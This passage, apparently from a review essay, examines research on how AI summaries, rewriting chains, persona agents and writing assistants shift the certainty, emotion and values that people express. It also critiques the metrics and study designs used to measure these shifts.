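One abstract concluded that two doses of the drug dulaglutide had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were taking certain other drugs. It also concluded that the drug had not affected their body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. It left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the finding on body mass index.

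Some of the changes the study counted are less serious. For example, a GPT-3.5 summary said that coffee "does not" cause significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat, where the original said that it "did not". Many readers would treat these as the same claim. The percentages therefore include both harmless changes of tense and changes that could affect a prescription.

Turning a description into a recommendation comes closest to changing a value, because a recommendation says what someone ought to do. One abstract stated that its findings had implications for government communicators, and Claude 2's summary said that communicators "should consider" more formal designs. The older models made this kind of change in only 1.5 to 3% of summaries when given the plain request.

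Telling models to avoid inaccuracies made most of them worse and roughly doubled the overall odds of a generalised conclusion, and nobody has established why. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science because none of its versions differed significantly from the abstracts. That result offers only limited reassurance, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a generalised conclusion twice as often as the abstracts did, and a test on 100 abstracts can easily miss a real difference.

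In this study, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarised 100 full medical articles. The researchers compared the results with summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise new research for other doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised, while the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. If 30% of the experts' summaries had generalised, for example, the same odds ratio would give about 68% for the models.

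Other human writers are less careful. Research reviewed by Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *From 'May' to 'Is'* suggests that the media inflate about 30% of scientific findings. Scientists do something similar in their own abstracts. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) had one model judge how strongly papers stated their main result. In some fields, the model usually rated the result as more strongly stated in the abstract than in the discussion, so a summary based on the abstract may start from an already strengthened claim.

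Belem and colleagues tested newer models: GPT-5.4-nano, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 8B, and one model each from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 series. The models rewrote single sentences, which is not summarising in the full sense but isolates what happens to words such as "may". Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged whether each sentence or its rewrite sounded more certain. On 240 pairs, its judgements matched the consensus of human readers better than the average reader's did, although the readers agreed with each other only weakly.

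The models changed how certain a scientific finding sounded in 37.5 to 64% of cases when asked simply to paraphrase it, and in 44 to 75% when asked for a version fit for the *New York Times*. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a claim more certain as less certain. The Claude and Gemini models often switched to phrases such as "scientists have discovered", which express no doubt, while GPT-5.4-nano mostly kept "we find" and the original verb.

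*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) suggests that conversational hedges are especially likely to be lost when text is shortened. When researchers had transcripts of Japanese medical videos condensed, these hedges tended to disappear, and any rise in formal hedges was too small to make up for the loss. People who write to a council rarely hedge like scientists and instead use phrases such as "I suppose" and "maybe it's just me". If the same thing happens to their letters, a summary will make a hesitant resident sound surer than a professor who expresses the same doubts formally.

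Published writing shows signs of the same change. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words became 22.8% rarer in abstracts on machine learning and language processing after language models came into wide use, falling from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The decline is consistent with AI assistance removing hedges, but the study only observed the trend, and a competitive field may also have started to reward bolder claims.

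*Generics in science communication* (2026) compares how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret unquantified claims. It warns that chatbots may describe findings more broadly than the scientists behind them would accept. The man with the letter could make the same complaint about "Supports higher taxes for village schools". He was willing to pay for one school, which the council had promised to keep, as long as enough children enrolled.

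### Why scores for accuracy and coverage miss these changes

Developers mostly judge summaries by whether they are accurate and whether they cover the main points. A typical accuracy score divides a summary into claims and checks each one against the source:

accuracy = claims that the source supports / claims in the summary

Both counts include only claims in the summary, so an omission doesn't count as an error. The summary "Resident would accept closure if fewer than fifteen children enrol" gets a perfect score because it contains one claim, which the letter supports.

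Coverage scores are meant to catch omissions. The best-known family, ROUGE, counts how many words or phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, usually written by a person. Suppose the reference for the man's letter is "Resident would pay more tax to keep school open". The summary "Resident wants more tax to keep school open" matches seven of the reference's nine words and scores 78%, though it presents the tax as something he wants rather than a sacrifice he would make. "Villager prefers a higher council bill to losing the school" preserves the sacrifice but scores 22%, because it matches only "to" and "school".

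Newer scores compare meanings instead of words and would do better on this pair. But a score based on a reference gives a system no credit for including something the reference leaves out, and this reference leaves out the man's condition about enrolment. Even a score that checks for every point in the letter usually needs a weight for each point. If all points are weighted equally, leaving out the condition lowers the score no more than leaving out the roof.

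A system can score well on accuracy and still change an article's political stance. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, ChatGPT scored 0.89 out of 1 on an automatic measure of accuracy, and an older system, PEGASUS, scored 0.94, but most of their summaries had a different political label from the original article. Some of those label changes were noise, but Liu, Feng and colleagues also observed that high-scoring systems selectively summarised one side of an argument, using information that was in the article.

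Automatic scores may overstate how accurate summaries are, even on plain facts. P³SUM scored 0.93 on the same measure, but when people checked its summaries of political articles from another dataset, they judged only 49% faithful to the facts. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but the change of dataset seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The scores can also penalise a summary that conveys a view well. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) points out that people often add context to a summary on purpose, whereas models more often make things up. Common evaluations count both as fabrication, which makes human summaries look worse than they are. For example, a clerk who knows the village might summarise a man's letter to the council as "Would pay more tax to keep the school, unless enrolment falls below fifteen (now nineteen)." An accuracy score would mark the nineteen as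 an error because it isn't in the letter, even though it shows councillors how close enrolment is to the level at which he would change his mind.

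## What happens when the changes repeat

A villager's opinion may pass through several AI systems before anybody acts on it. One system writes the villager's post, another summarises it for the clerk's digest, a third turns the digest into a briefing, and a councillor asks a fourth for the main points. Each system after the first has only the previous one's text as evidence of what the villager meant. Changes too small to matter in one rewrite could add up over several, or later rewrites could undo them.

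### A constant pull towards one point

Tsirtsis and colleagues describe one pass through an AI system with a simple rule. Let x be a stance between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). The system turns it into

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

Here ν is the neutral point, the one stance that the system leaves alone, and m is a number between 0 and 1. Subtracting ν from both sides gives f(x) − ν = m(x − ν), so each pass multiplies the distance from the neutral point by m. After n passes, a stance that started at x₀ has become

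xₙ = ν + mⁿ(x₀ − ν)

"Neutral" doesn't mean balanced. A system with ν = .7 leaves mild support unchanged and moves everything else towards it.

In an invented example, m = .9, ν = .7, and a villager starts at .3, moderately against a proposal. Her expressed stance is about .34 after one pass, .46 after five and .56 after ten. It crosses the middle of the scale on the seventh pass, so she then appears to support the proposal she opposes, although no single pass moved her expressed stance by more than .04. A second villager who starts at .9 comes out at .77 after ten passes. The two began .6 apart and end .21 apart, so repetition has also made them sound more alike.

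If passes followed this rule exactly, no information would be lost, because anyone who knew m, ν and n could work back from .56 to .3. Real passes also introduce accidental errors, and once the differences between people have shrunk enough, those errors can hide the differences that remain. In *Who Remembers What?*, Acharjee, Aich and colleagues (2025) apply the data-processing inequality to chains like this. If each system sees only the previous text, the tenth version can't contain more information about the original than the ninth. They note that it may contain just as much, for example if every system copied its input.

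Real chains can depart from the rule in several ways. A system may have more than one resting point. In *Stance Drift*, GPT-5.4 turned mild views on both sides into strong ones, so repeated passes through it might well move people's expressed views apart instead of together. Chains also mix systems and tasks, each pulling stances toward its own resting point. The later passes then affect the result more, because each pass shrinks the effect of earlier ones. A single error, such as a lost "not", can also move a stance to the other side of the scale, and the next system receives only the altered text.

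The rule also assumes that a stance's next position on the scale depends only on its current one. But a language model receives words, so two letters with the same stance might end up at quite different positions.

### A hundred passes

Researchers have studied repeated retelling since Frederic Bartlett's 1932 experiments, in which stories became simpler and changed in meaning as people passed them on. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran this kind of experiment with AI systems, building on work by Acerbi and Stubbersfield in 2023 and later by Perez and colleagues. They gave a text to Gemini 3.0 Flash, told it that the text came from an AI agent, and asked it to share the important parts with the next agent. A new call to the model, with no memory of earlier calls, then received the result and the same instruction. After 100 passes, a final call prepared the text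 for a human reader. The researchers usually ran 100 separate chains for each text.

One of their studies fits the rule well. They wrote ten short texts that made the same claims about artificial sweeteners with different degrees of confidence, from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". The texts initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0 to 10 scale of assertiveness. After 100 passes, the hedged texts had become firmer and the assertive ones milder, until all scored around 4.4 and the range had shrunk from 4.81 points to 0.60. A small part of the original difference remained, as the rule predicts, with the hedged texts averaging 4.29 and the assertive ones 4.54.

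The most assertive texts lost more (2.27 points) than the most hedged ones gained (1.70). Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect that this is because the model has an implicit norm against overclaiming. A constant pull toward 4.4 would also produce this difference, because the most assertive text started about 2.8 points above 4.4 and the most hedged one about 2.0 below it.

A pull towards moderate confidence might also explain why most of the models that Belem and colleagues tested raised the certainty of scientific claims more often than they lowered it. Scientists hedge a lot, so their sentences may usually start below the moderate level that models tend to produce.

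The rule fails for emotion. The researchers wrote five versions of a post in which someone leaves a job after five years and moves to a new city, and had a model rate the emotion's intensity from 1 to 7.

| Version of the post | Intensity at the start | After 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Flat announcement | 2.30 | 1.06 |
| Mild | 3.16 | 1.83 |
| Moderate | 4.02 | 3.17 |
| Strong | 5.05 | 1.50 |
| Overwhelming | 6.75 | 3.65 |

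Every version became calmer, but the strong one ended up calmer than the mild one. This reversal could not happen if each pass kept the more intense of two texts more intense, so something in the wording besides intensity must have affected what survived. The strong post combined "thrilled" with "terrified", and its tone went from clearly positive to slightly negative. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that the chains removed the happy context and left language that reads as distress.

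Another study started from a balanced text about access to personal data. The text attributed three views to the people who hold them (wider access helps institutions, it exposes people to misuse, and restraint can build trust) and said that every approach involves trade-offs. After 100 passes, the texts contained an average of 0.91 of the three views, by a keyword count, and 59% still acknowledged a trade-off. Many texts now offered a framework for thinking about the issue instead of views that people held. On a model-rated scale from 1 (only viewpoints) to 5 (only a framework), the average rose from 1.33 to 3.29.

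That average combines chains that kept the viewpoints with chains that lost them completely, so the chains did not settle at a single level in between. The final scores had a standard deviation of 1.88, close to the largest possible for that average, about 1.98. If the scores are whole numbers, more than four in five chains must have ended at 1 or 5.

The same arithmetic makes one of the paper's results less reassuring. The texts' average advocacy score rose only from 1.04 to 1.88 out of 5, and Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the chains changed how the issue was presented without favouring a position. But the standard deviation was 1.46, so at least about one chain in seven must have scored 4 or 5, at or near the score for explicitly prescriptive language. These texts may have recommended different things and so had no bias in common, but someone who read only one of them would have got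 advice instead of a balanced account.

### The last pass

Most of this concerns how people express themselves. The study of particular emotions comes closer to their values because one of them, moral disgust, is a judgement that somebody has done wrong. The researchers wrote five more posts about changing jobs, each dominated by a different emotion, and had a model name the main emotion at intervals.

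| Emotion in the original | Still the main emotion after 100 passes | After the final call, for a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

After 100 passes, the model classified 61% of the disgusted posts as hopeful. Some of these may have been flat rather than hopeful, because the model had to pick one of five emotions, with no option for "none". On a separate scale, the tone of these posts had risen from extremely negative to roughly neutral. The post was also about someone starting a new job in Seattle, which sounds hopeful once the condemnation is removed. But the model's rating for hope more than doubled, from 1.36 to 2.95 out of 5, so the chains probably also added some optimism.

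The final call changed the anxious posts more than the hundred passes before it did, and made more than half of them hopeful. Ghafouri and Ferrara think that an instruction to write for a human reader activates the model's training to be helpful, and that this training makes its writing more positive. They didn't test this by varying the instruction or the training. Still, the result suggests that the purpose of the last pass can matter more than the number of passes. A villager's anger at the council, for example, might survive the digest and the briefing, then disappear when a councillor's assistant rewrites the briefing to be pleasant to read.

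### Losing facts and changing values

A chain can change the values in a text even if every remaining fact is correct, and losing facts doesn't always misrepresent anyone's values. Another of Ghafouri and Ferrara's studies used an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. Of the 26 details they tracked, an average of 8.8 remained after 100 passes. Most of the losses happened within the first 20 passes, and the text shrank to about 50 words. The city's name always remained, but hedges such as "likely to increase" typically disappeared after one pass.

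Much of this is less alarming than it sounds, because the agents were asked for the important parts and left out the rest. Omitting the 12,000 square feet that the libraries will gain doesn't misrepresent anyone's values. But the article also quoted a councilman, Robert Tran, who had voted against the plan because he expected it to run over budget. Only 1% of the readers tested on the final version could identify him, so the lost detail also hid who held the opposing view.

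The study of political arguments separates facts from values more clearly. The researchers wrote one text about allowing apartment buildings in single-family neighbourhoods and another about letting a controversial speaker appear at a university. Each text contained two arguments for and two against. On each side, one argument was of a kind that earlier research had found persuasive and the other was weaker. The researchers listed eight ideas for each argument and counted how many were still in the text.

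After 100 passes, the strong arguments had kept 25% of their ideas and the weak ones 14%. Arguments for and against kept similar shares, 19% and 20%, so the chains showed no clear directional bias on these two issues. The weaker arguments lost more of their ideas because they shared a text with other arguments. The environmental case for apartments kept 34% of its ideas when it was paraphrased alone, but only 14% when it was in the same text as the other three arguments. The free-speech case for the university speaker kept 18% alone and 27% when combined with others.

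This could distort a digest of the villagers' letters even if it counted the letters for and against closure correctly. If most of the other letters mention the bus ride, the first reason the digest drops may be one man's objection that closing the school would break a promise. The council would then learn that he opposes closure but not why.

The researchers then asked about 200 people to read either the original text about the university speaker or the final version from a chain. Average support for the invitation was almost the same in both groups, at 4.84 and 4.71 out of 7. But readers of the final version gave more importance to safety (4.43 out of 5, compared with 4.00), felt less sure of their own position, and found the text much less balanced. Measuring only people's stances would not have shown the change in how they weighed safety. That result comes from one text and is one of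 several outcomes, so it needs repeating.

Readers noticed some of the losses. They found the shortened library article less informative and the emotional posts less genuine. But they found the texts about sweeteners more credible after 100 passes, whether the original was hedged or assertive. Readers may therefore trust a text more after repeated rewriting has removed its author's doubts.

### Whether people would do better

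*Lost Before Translation* uses one model and one instruction, and has no chains of human writers. Acharjee and colleagues compared human chains with model chains. They took more than 200 paragraphs from news, medicine, law and other fields, and had five people in turn summarise each in 50 to 60 words, with each person after the first seeing only the previous summary. Language models, including LLaMA3-8B, Mistral-Saba, Qwen2.5 and Gemma, did the same task. Invented material built up more in the human chains, and the researchers conclude that language models can preserve meaning better than people over several steps.

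However, the task may have favoured the models. The first summary was already only 50 to 60 words long, so a model could score well by copying it almost unchanged four times, while a person asked to summarise it probably felt obliged to change something.

The measures also have gaps. The researchers measured drift by comparing each summary with the one before it:

IDR = the average of 1 − similarity(Sᵢ₋₁, Sᵢ)

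where Sᵢ is the text after i steps. A chain that ruins a text at the first step and then repeats the result does well on this measure. Another measure adds up −p log p over the facts in the original, where p is the probability that a fact has survived. The researchers treat a low total as a sign that meaning has survived. But −p log p is zero when p is 1 and also approaches zero as p does, so a chain that had certainly lost every fact would get a perfect score.

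A third measure tests whether each summary follows from the original, so it detects invented material but not omissions. It is the best evidence for the claim that human chains accumulate more false material. None of the measures shows whether people or models better preserve an author's values, since a person who retells the man's letter may get the number of children wrong and still remember that he felt betrayed.

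### Agents that represent people

Besides chains, in which each system passes on a text, researchers build groups of agents that speak for people. They assign each agent an identity and let the agents argue. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, tested whether such agents express their assigned values and whether they keep them.

They based about 1,200 characters on real respondents to the World Values Survey. Each character had a position on two dimensions that researchers use to compare cultures. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values. Pairs of agents discussed topics such as retirement ages and limits on farmers' water use. After each conversation, an agent received a summary to take into the next one, including any effect the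 conversation had on the agent's values. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged what values the agents had expressed.

| Model | Expressed the assigned values at the start | Changed later | Traditional and survival values at the end (10.3% assigned) | Balanced on both dimensions at the end (19.8% assigned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 18.4% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 37.2% | 7.7% |
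| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 39.2% | 6.6% |

The first two columns use the stricter of two scoring methods. Under the more lenient one, 37.1% to 52.5% of agents expressed the right values at the start, so the result doesn't depend much on the method.

The low rates of later change could follow a large initial change, because a strong enough pull leaves little to change after the first pass. With m = .2 in the rule above, one pass covers 80% of the distance to the neutral point. An agent that abandons its assigned values in its first conversation and then keeps the wrong ones counts as stable. The study's measure also makes change look rarer than it was, because it compares an agent's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two and averages only about six conversations.

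The agents moved toward several different combinations of values. Moderate positions became rarer, and the combination of traditional and survival values became more common, but so did several unusual combinations, such as secular and survival values. Anyone who used these agents to estimate what a population thinks would get the wrong mix of values.

Part of this may come from the topics, since conversations about pay, pensions and water are likely to make almost anybody talk about security, and a judge could mistake that for survival values. Atif and colleagues treat their percentages as approximate and rely on the overall pattern. Researchers could check whether the topics are responsible by having the real survey respondents discuss them and giving the transcripts to the same judge.

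Agents instructed to be persuasive were more likely to express the wrong values. The odds were about three times as high for the two Google models and five times as high for GPT-4o. The researchers assigned the styles at random, so the instruction itself probably caused the increase. They suggest that it makes a model look for the argument that sounds best and neglect the character's own outlook. A villager who asks for a more persuasive letter could likewise get one that expresses values they don't hold.

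The share of GPT-4o agents that expressed the right values rose from 44.2% to 71% when the characters were described only by their values, without personal details. Details such as age, religion and occupation may lead a model to guess a person's values even when it has been told what they are. But this test used only 82 characters, chosen to cover all the combinations of values evenly. It therefore probably included fewer moderate characters, whose positions were hard for the models to preserve, and some of the improvement may come from that.

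### When people influence each other

In all these experiments the original author drops out at the start. On a social network, people keep posting, read what others have posted, and sometimes change their minds. Tsirtsis and colleagues study this with an established model of social influence, by Friedkin and Johnsen, in which people repeatedly weigh their own first opinion against the current opinions of their neighbours. They add an AI system that alters each opinion on its way from the writer to the reader:

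xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t))

xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and xᵢ(0) is their starting opinion. Their stubbornness, λᵢ, is the weight they keep giving to that starting opinion. Wᵢⱼ is how much attention person i gives to person j, and each person's attention adds up to 1. The function f is one pass through the AI system.

Suppose that everyone starts at .5 and has a stubbornness of .2, and that the system has m = .9 and ν = .7 as before. A single rewrite turns .5 into .52, a shift of .02. In the first round, people give a weight of .2 to their own .5 and .8 to the .52 they read, which brings them to .516. They then post from .516, the system raises this to about .534, and everybody moves a little further. Opinions settle when another round leaves them unchanged:

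x = .2 × .5 + .8 × (.9x + .07)

.28x = .156

x ≈ .557

The final shift is about .057, nearly three times the effect of one rewrite. In each round, people give a weight of .2 to their own first opinion, .72 to what their neighbours really think, and .08 to the system's neutral point. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the system to an "invisible neighbor" whose opinion never changes. Because everybody in this population agrees, the .72 only reflects the opinion they already share. The final opinion therefore depends on the other two weights, and is five parts first opinion and two parts neutral point.

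For populations in which everyone is equally stubborn and has equal influence overall, the paper proves a general formula:

final shift = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × shift from one rewrite

With m = .9 and ν = .7, and everyone starting at .5, stubbornness makes a very large difference:

| Stubbornness (λ) | Multiplier | Final shift |
|---|---|---|
| .05 | 6.6 | .131 |
| .2 | 2.9 | .057 |
| .5 | 0.9 | .018 |
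| .8 | 0.2 | .005 |

In the model, the network amplifies the AI system's bias if people's stubbornness is below about .47 and weakens it if their stubbornness is higher. The paper assumes values for stubbornness without measuring it, so the model doesn't prove that networks magnify the biases of AI systems in practice.

The researchers also ran simulations on real social networks. Their main results come from a network of about 81,000 Twitter users and 1.8 million connections, and networks from Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results. They replaced the straight-line rule with curves fitted to Gemma 3 12B's rewrites on each topic, and had a fixed share of users put every post through the model. Without AI, the average opinion on abortion started against it and stayed there. As more people used the model, the average opinion became more favourable, in line with the bias of the model's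 individual rewrites. When 60% of people used it, the final shift was up to 8.9 times as large as the average effect of one rewrite on people's initial opinions. The shift was greatest when the two sides were almost equal in size and the model favoured the smaller one.

The 8.9 is a ratio, and the highest of many. A modest shift can be many times larger than a very small one, so the figure doesn't mean that the population moved most of the way from one side to the other.

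The researchers used real network connections in these simulations but invented the users' opinions, scattering supporters and opponents at random, while real users often follow people who agree with them. The simulated users who adopt the model also accept every rewrite, and their readers take each post at face value. If readers recognised machine-written enthusiasm and discounted it, as the woman's sister did with her post, the shift would be smaller. The simulations also leave people's own opinions unchanged when they see their posts rewritten. If those opinions did change, the shift might be larger.

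The curves also depend on the score that Tsirtsis and colleagues used to measure opinions, which may respond partly to style. If a change of style alters the score, it counts as a change of opinion in the simulation and spreads through the network.

In a further version, the researchers let stubbornness and AI use vary. People held on to their first opinion less as their neighbours disagreed with it more, and they used AI less as their own views became more extreme. The averages still moved in the direction of the model's bias. They moved further when disagreement reduced people's stubbornness less, whereas in the main simulations they moved further when people were less stubborn. The size of the effect, and even what increases it, depends on how people respond to disagreement, so the researchers would need to follow real users over time to know whether a network amplifies the bias. They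 propose a large study on a working platform.

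## Experiments with writers and readers

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had people write about politics with and without AI, then asked thousands of strangers what kind of person had written each text and what that person thought. Unlike in most of the tests above, writers had a chance to correct the AI system's text, and readers had to judge the person behind it.

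### The same opinion in two paragraphs

The main study ran from 13 June to 21 July 2025 with 1,501 adults in the United Kingdom. Each writer received three political propositions from a pool of 100, on subjects such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. For each proposition, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and turned the reasons into a paragraph of at least 100 words.

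A model then wrote a second paragraph from either the rating, the bullet points or the writer's full paragraph, chosen at random. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT-4o. The researchers asked the writers to edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Finally, the writers said which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone.

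Writers edited the AI paragraph in only 23% of cases, and mostly very lightly. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, preferred their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. They had already written their own paragraph, so they weren't choosing the AI version to save effort. About half of those who preferred the AI version, or a third of all cases, said it reflected their opinion better than what they had written.

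The researchers then had 10,017 other people rate ten paragraphs each, without telling them who had written the paragraphs or that AI was involved. The table compares readers' ratings of the AI paragraphs, including any edits, with their ratings of the same people's own paragraphs. It leaves out cases where writers preferred their own version, since they would probably not have sent the AI version. Including those cases didn't change the results much.

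| What readers judged | Change with AI, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| How informative the text was | +23.4 |
| The writer's optimism | +9.6 |
| How clear the text was | +9.5 |
| How relevant the text was | +8.7 |
| The writer's confidence | +7.8 |
| How extreme the writer's political opinion was | +4.5 |
| The writer's friendliness | +4.5 |
| The writer's openness to changing their view | −0.8 |
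| The writer's disgust | −3.5 |
| The writer's anger | −3.7 |

With AI, the writers also seemed better educated, richer and more likely to be native speakers of English.

"More extreme" here means further from the middle on either side, so the 4.5 points are not evidence of a directional bias. They do support the finding in *Stance Drift* that models strengthen moderate views, because the readers here were people rather than a model, and they still found the AI paragraphs more extreme. But the change was small compared with the full step from "agree" to "agree strongly" that GPT-5.4 usually introduced. The models and tasks differed too much for an exact comparison, but the smaller change fits the suspicion that AI readers exaggerate.

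The AI paragraphs expressed stronger opinions but less anger. Readers might therefore take the man who thought closing the school would be a betrayal for a confident supporter of village schools, and not realise he felt the council had wronged anyone.

AI also made the writers seem more alike. A writer at the 10th percentile for confidence gained 18.3 points, while one at the 90th gained 2.6. Chance may explain some of that difference. Each paragraph had only about ten readers, so some of the lowest scores were partly bad luck and would probably have risen with ten new readers even without AI. But this kind of luck affects paragraphs written with and without AI, so it doesn't explain why the confidence ratings were less spread out with AI (their standard deviation fell from 24.1 to 20.5). A council that received such letters would find it harder to tell hesitant residents from confident ones.

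### How much the author supplies

The less the writer gave the model, the more readers' impressions changed. The table shows the average size of the change, in either direction, across the 20 qualities that readers rated from 0 to 100.

| What the model received | Average change, in points |
|---|---|
| Only the rating | 10.5 |
| The bullet points | 10.2 |
| The full paragraph, with a request to "improve" it | 6.0 |
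| The full paragraph, with a request to "rewrite" it | 4.8 |

The three models hardly differed, with averages of 8.8, 8.7 and 8.6 points.

Bullet points did surprisingly little better than a bare number, even though they give the model the writer's own reasons. A model given only the number 80 has to invent every reason. But the averages include qualities such as clarity and informativeness, which a model can raise however little it knows about the writer. They also don't measure whether readers credited the writer with the right reasons.

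For extremity alone, the effect was largest with bullet points. One untested explanation is that the researchers asked for the key reasons for an opinion, and people who list those tend to leave out their doubts, so the model has only one side of the argument to turn into prose. The woman's note about the school was unusual because it included a doubt, "not efficient I know".

### Whether the AI versions corrected a wrong impression

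People's own paragraphs may give readers the wrong idea of them, so these changes aren't necessarily distortions. Someone who writes badly may seem unsure of a view that they hold firmly, and a clearer paragraph could then give readers a more accurate impression. The results are consistent with this, because AI changed readers' impressions most where the human paragraph had made a weak one.

Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with what the writers had reported about themselves, such as how confident they were. On average, readers' impressions were less accurate with AI than without it, even though many writers thought that the AI version reflected their opinion better.

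Self-reports are also an imperfect standard, because people may overstate their confidence or misjudge how extreme they are. But if people generally overstated their confidence, texts that made them seem more confident should have brought readers' judgments closer to the self-reports, which makes the loss of accuracy more telling.

### What writers say they would accept

The same writers rated how acceptable they would find various effects of AI assistance, from 0 (not at all) to 100. They welcomed seeming clearer (80.8 on average), more informative (72.5) and more relevant (71.7). They generally disliked the idea of AI changing how readers saw their political opinions, emotions or background. Seeming more extreme averaged 35.0. Figures the researchers later derived from these answers suggest that about 69% of writers objected to seeming more extreme and about 45% to seeming more moderate.

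Writers therefore objected to a change that the AI paragraphs tended to make, but chose those paragraphs anyway. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, because an average shift of 4.5 points is compatible with many paragraphs being no more extreme than the writer's own. A writer who disliked the change in general may have found nothing wrong with the paragraph they were shown. Others may have noticed the change and accepted it for the extra clarity. Ignorance of the risk is unlikely to explain the choice, since warning a new group of writers about these effects had no reliable influence on how often they edited or preferred the AI text.

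Writers also couldn't see what impression readers formed of them. The woman can check whether a post says she would pay more tax, but because she already knows who she is, she can't easily tell whether it makes her sound like a high-income graduate with no doubts.

### Trust and persuasion

In June 2026, Röttger and colleagues ran two more experiments to find out whether these impressions affect what readers do and think. They used 400 pairs of paragraphs from the main study in which the AI version was based on bullet points. In half of the pairs, the AI version had changed readers' impressions very little, and in the other half it had changed them a great deal.

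In the first experiment, 802 readers played a game about trust. For each paragraph, a reader had 20p and could give any part of it to the paragraph's author. The researchers said that they would triple this amount and that the author would then decide how much to return. A reader who trusted the author would therefore give more. (No author actually took part, and the researchers returned one and a half times whatever each reader had given.)

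In the second experiment, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. The researchers measured how far each reader moved towards the paragraph's position on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Advantage of the AI version over the human one | All pairs | Pairs with small changes | Pairs with large changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money given to the author, out of 20p | +1.56p | +0.58p | +2.49p |
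| Movement towards the paragraph's position | +1.41 points | No clear difference | +2.87 points |

Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the extra trust and persuasion come specifically from AI that distorts, not from AI assistance in general. The design doesn't quite support that. They sorted the pairs by how much the AI version differed from the human one, and the differences tended to be largest where the human paragraph was weak. An AI paragraph of ordinary quality would have a bigger advantage over a weak human paragraph than over a good one, whether or not it misrepresented the writer. The measure of change also includes gains in clarity and informativeness, which are themselves reasons to find a text persuasive. To isolate the effect of misrepresentation, researchers would need AI paragraphs that are equally well written but differ in how accurately they convey the writer's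 view.

Even so, the texts that most changed readers' impressions of their authors also gained the most from AI. In the simulations of social networks described earlier, a rewritten post had no more influence on its readers than an unedited one. If people give more weight to rewritten posts, the model's bias could spread further than those simulations suggest.

All of these results come from British people writing about politics, on propositions that the researchers picked. The results of the main study held when the researchers left out people who said they knew or cared little about the issue. But the writing had no consequences outside the study, and a woman trying to save her village school might read a draft more carefully than a paid participant would. Her readers might also know her, or recognise the prose as AI-written and discount it. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones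 have replaced them. This also applies to the two experiments of June 2026, because they reused the old paragraphs.

### When the author hasn't written anything yet

Everyone in Röttger's main study wrote a paragraph before seeing one from a model. Many people start with the model's draft instead, and they may not have decided what they think before they read it.

In an experiment reported alongside their tests on student essays, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, however they liked. They classed 28 of the 55 as light users, who had the model write little or none of the text, leaving 27 heavy users. They then used GPT-4o to classify each essay as arguing that money leads to happiness, arguing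 that it doesn't, or staying neutral.

The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without AI. This is a relative increase, so it could mean a difference between 10% and 17% or between 50% and 84%. Each person wrote only one essay, so the figure compares essays by different people and doesn't measure changes to any essay. The paper's introduction describes it as a 70% change in the essays' stance from for or against to neutral, which sounds as if seven in ten essays had lost their position.

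If the reported *t* = 2.44 comes from comparing the two shares of neutral essays directly, the share rose from about 42% to about 71%. That is roughly eight more neutral essays among the 27 than the control group's rate would predict. The estimate can't be exact because the published numbers are slightly inconsistent. The test implies 71 essays, but the groups add up to 72, and no whole numbers of neutral essays out of 45 and 27 give an increase of exactly 68.9%.

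A bigger difficulty is that participants chose how much to use the model, since the researchers randomly assigned only access to it. People without a strong view on money and happiness may have been more willing to let a model write the essay, and they might have written neutral essays without it. The researchers asked participants beforehand about their writing habits and attitudes to AI, but not what they thought about money, so we can't tell whether heavy users had a view before they started writing.

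The randomised comparison is between the 45 people without access to AI and all 55 with it. If the light users wrote neutral essays as often as the people without access, the estimate above implies that about 56% of the 55 essays would be neutral, compared with 42% of the others. In a study of this size, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in seven.

The judge, GPT-4o, may also make errors, because AI readers have particular trouble with neutral texts. It may classify an essay as neutral when a model has organised it into arguments for each side, even if the essay ends with an answer.

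Heavy AI users found their essays much less in their own voice and somewhat less creative than people without AI found theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays.

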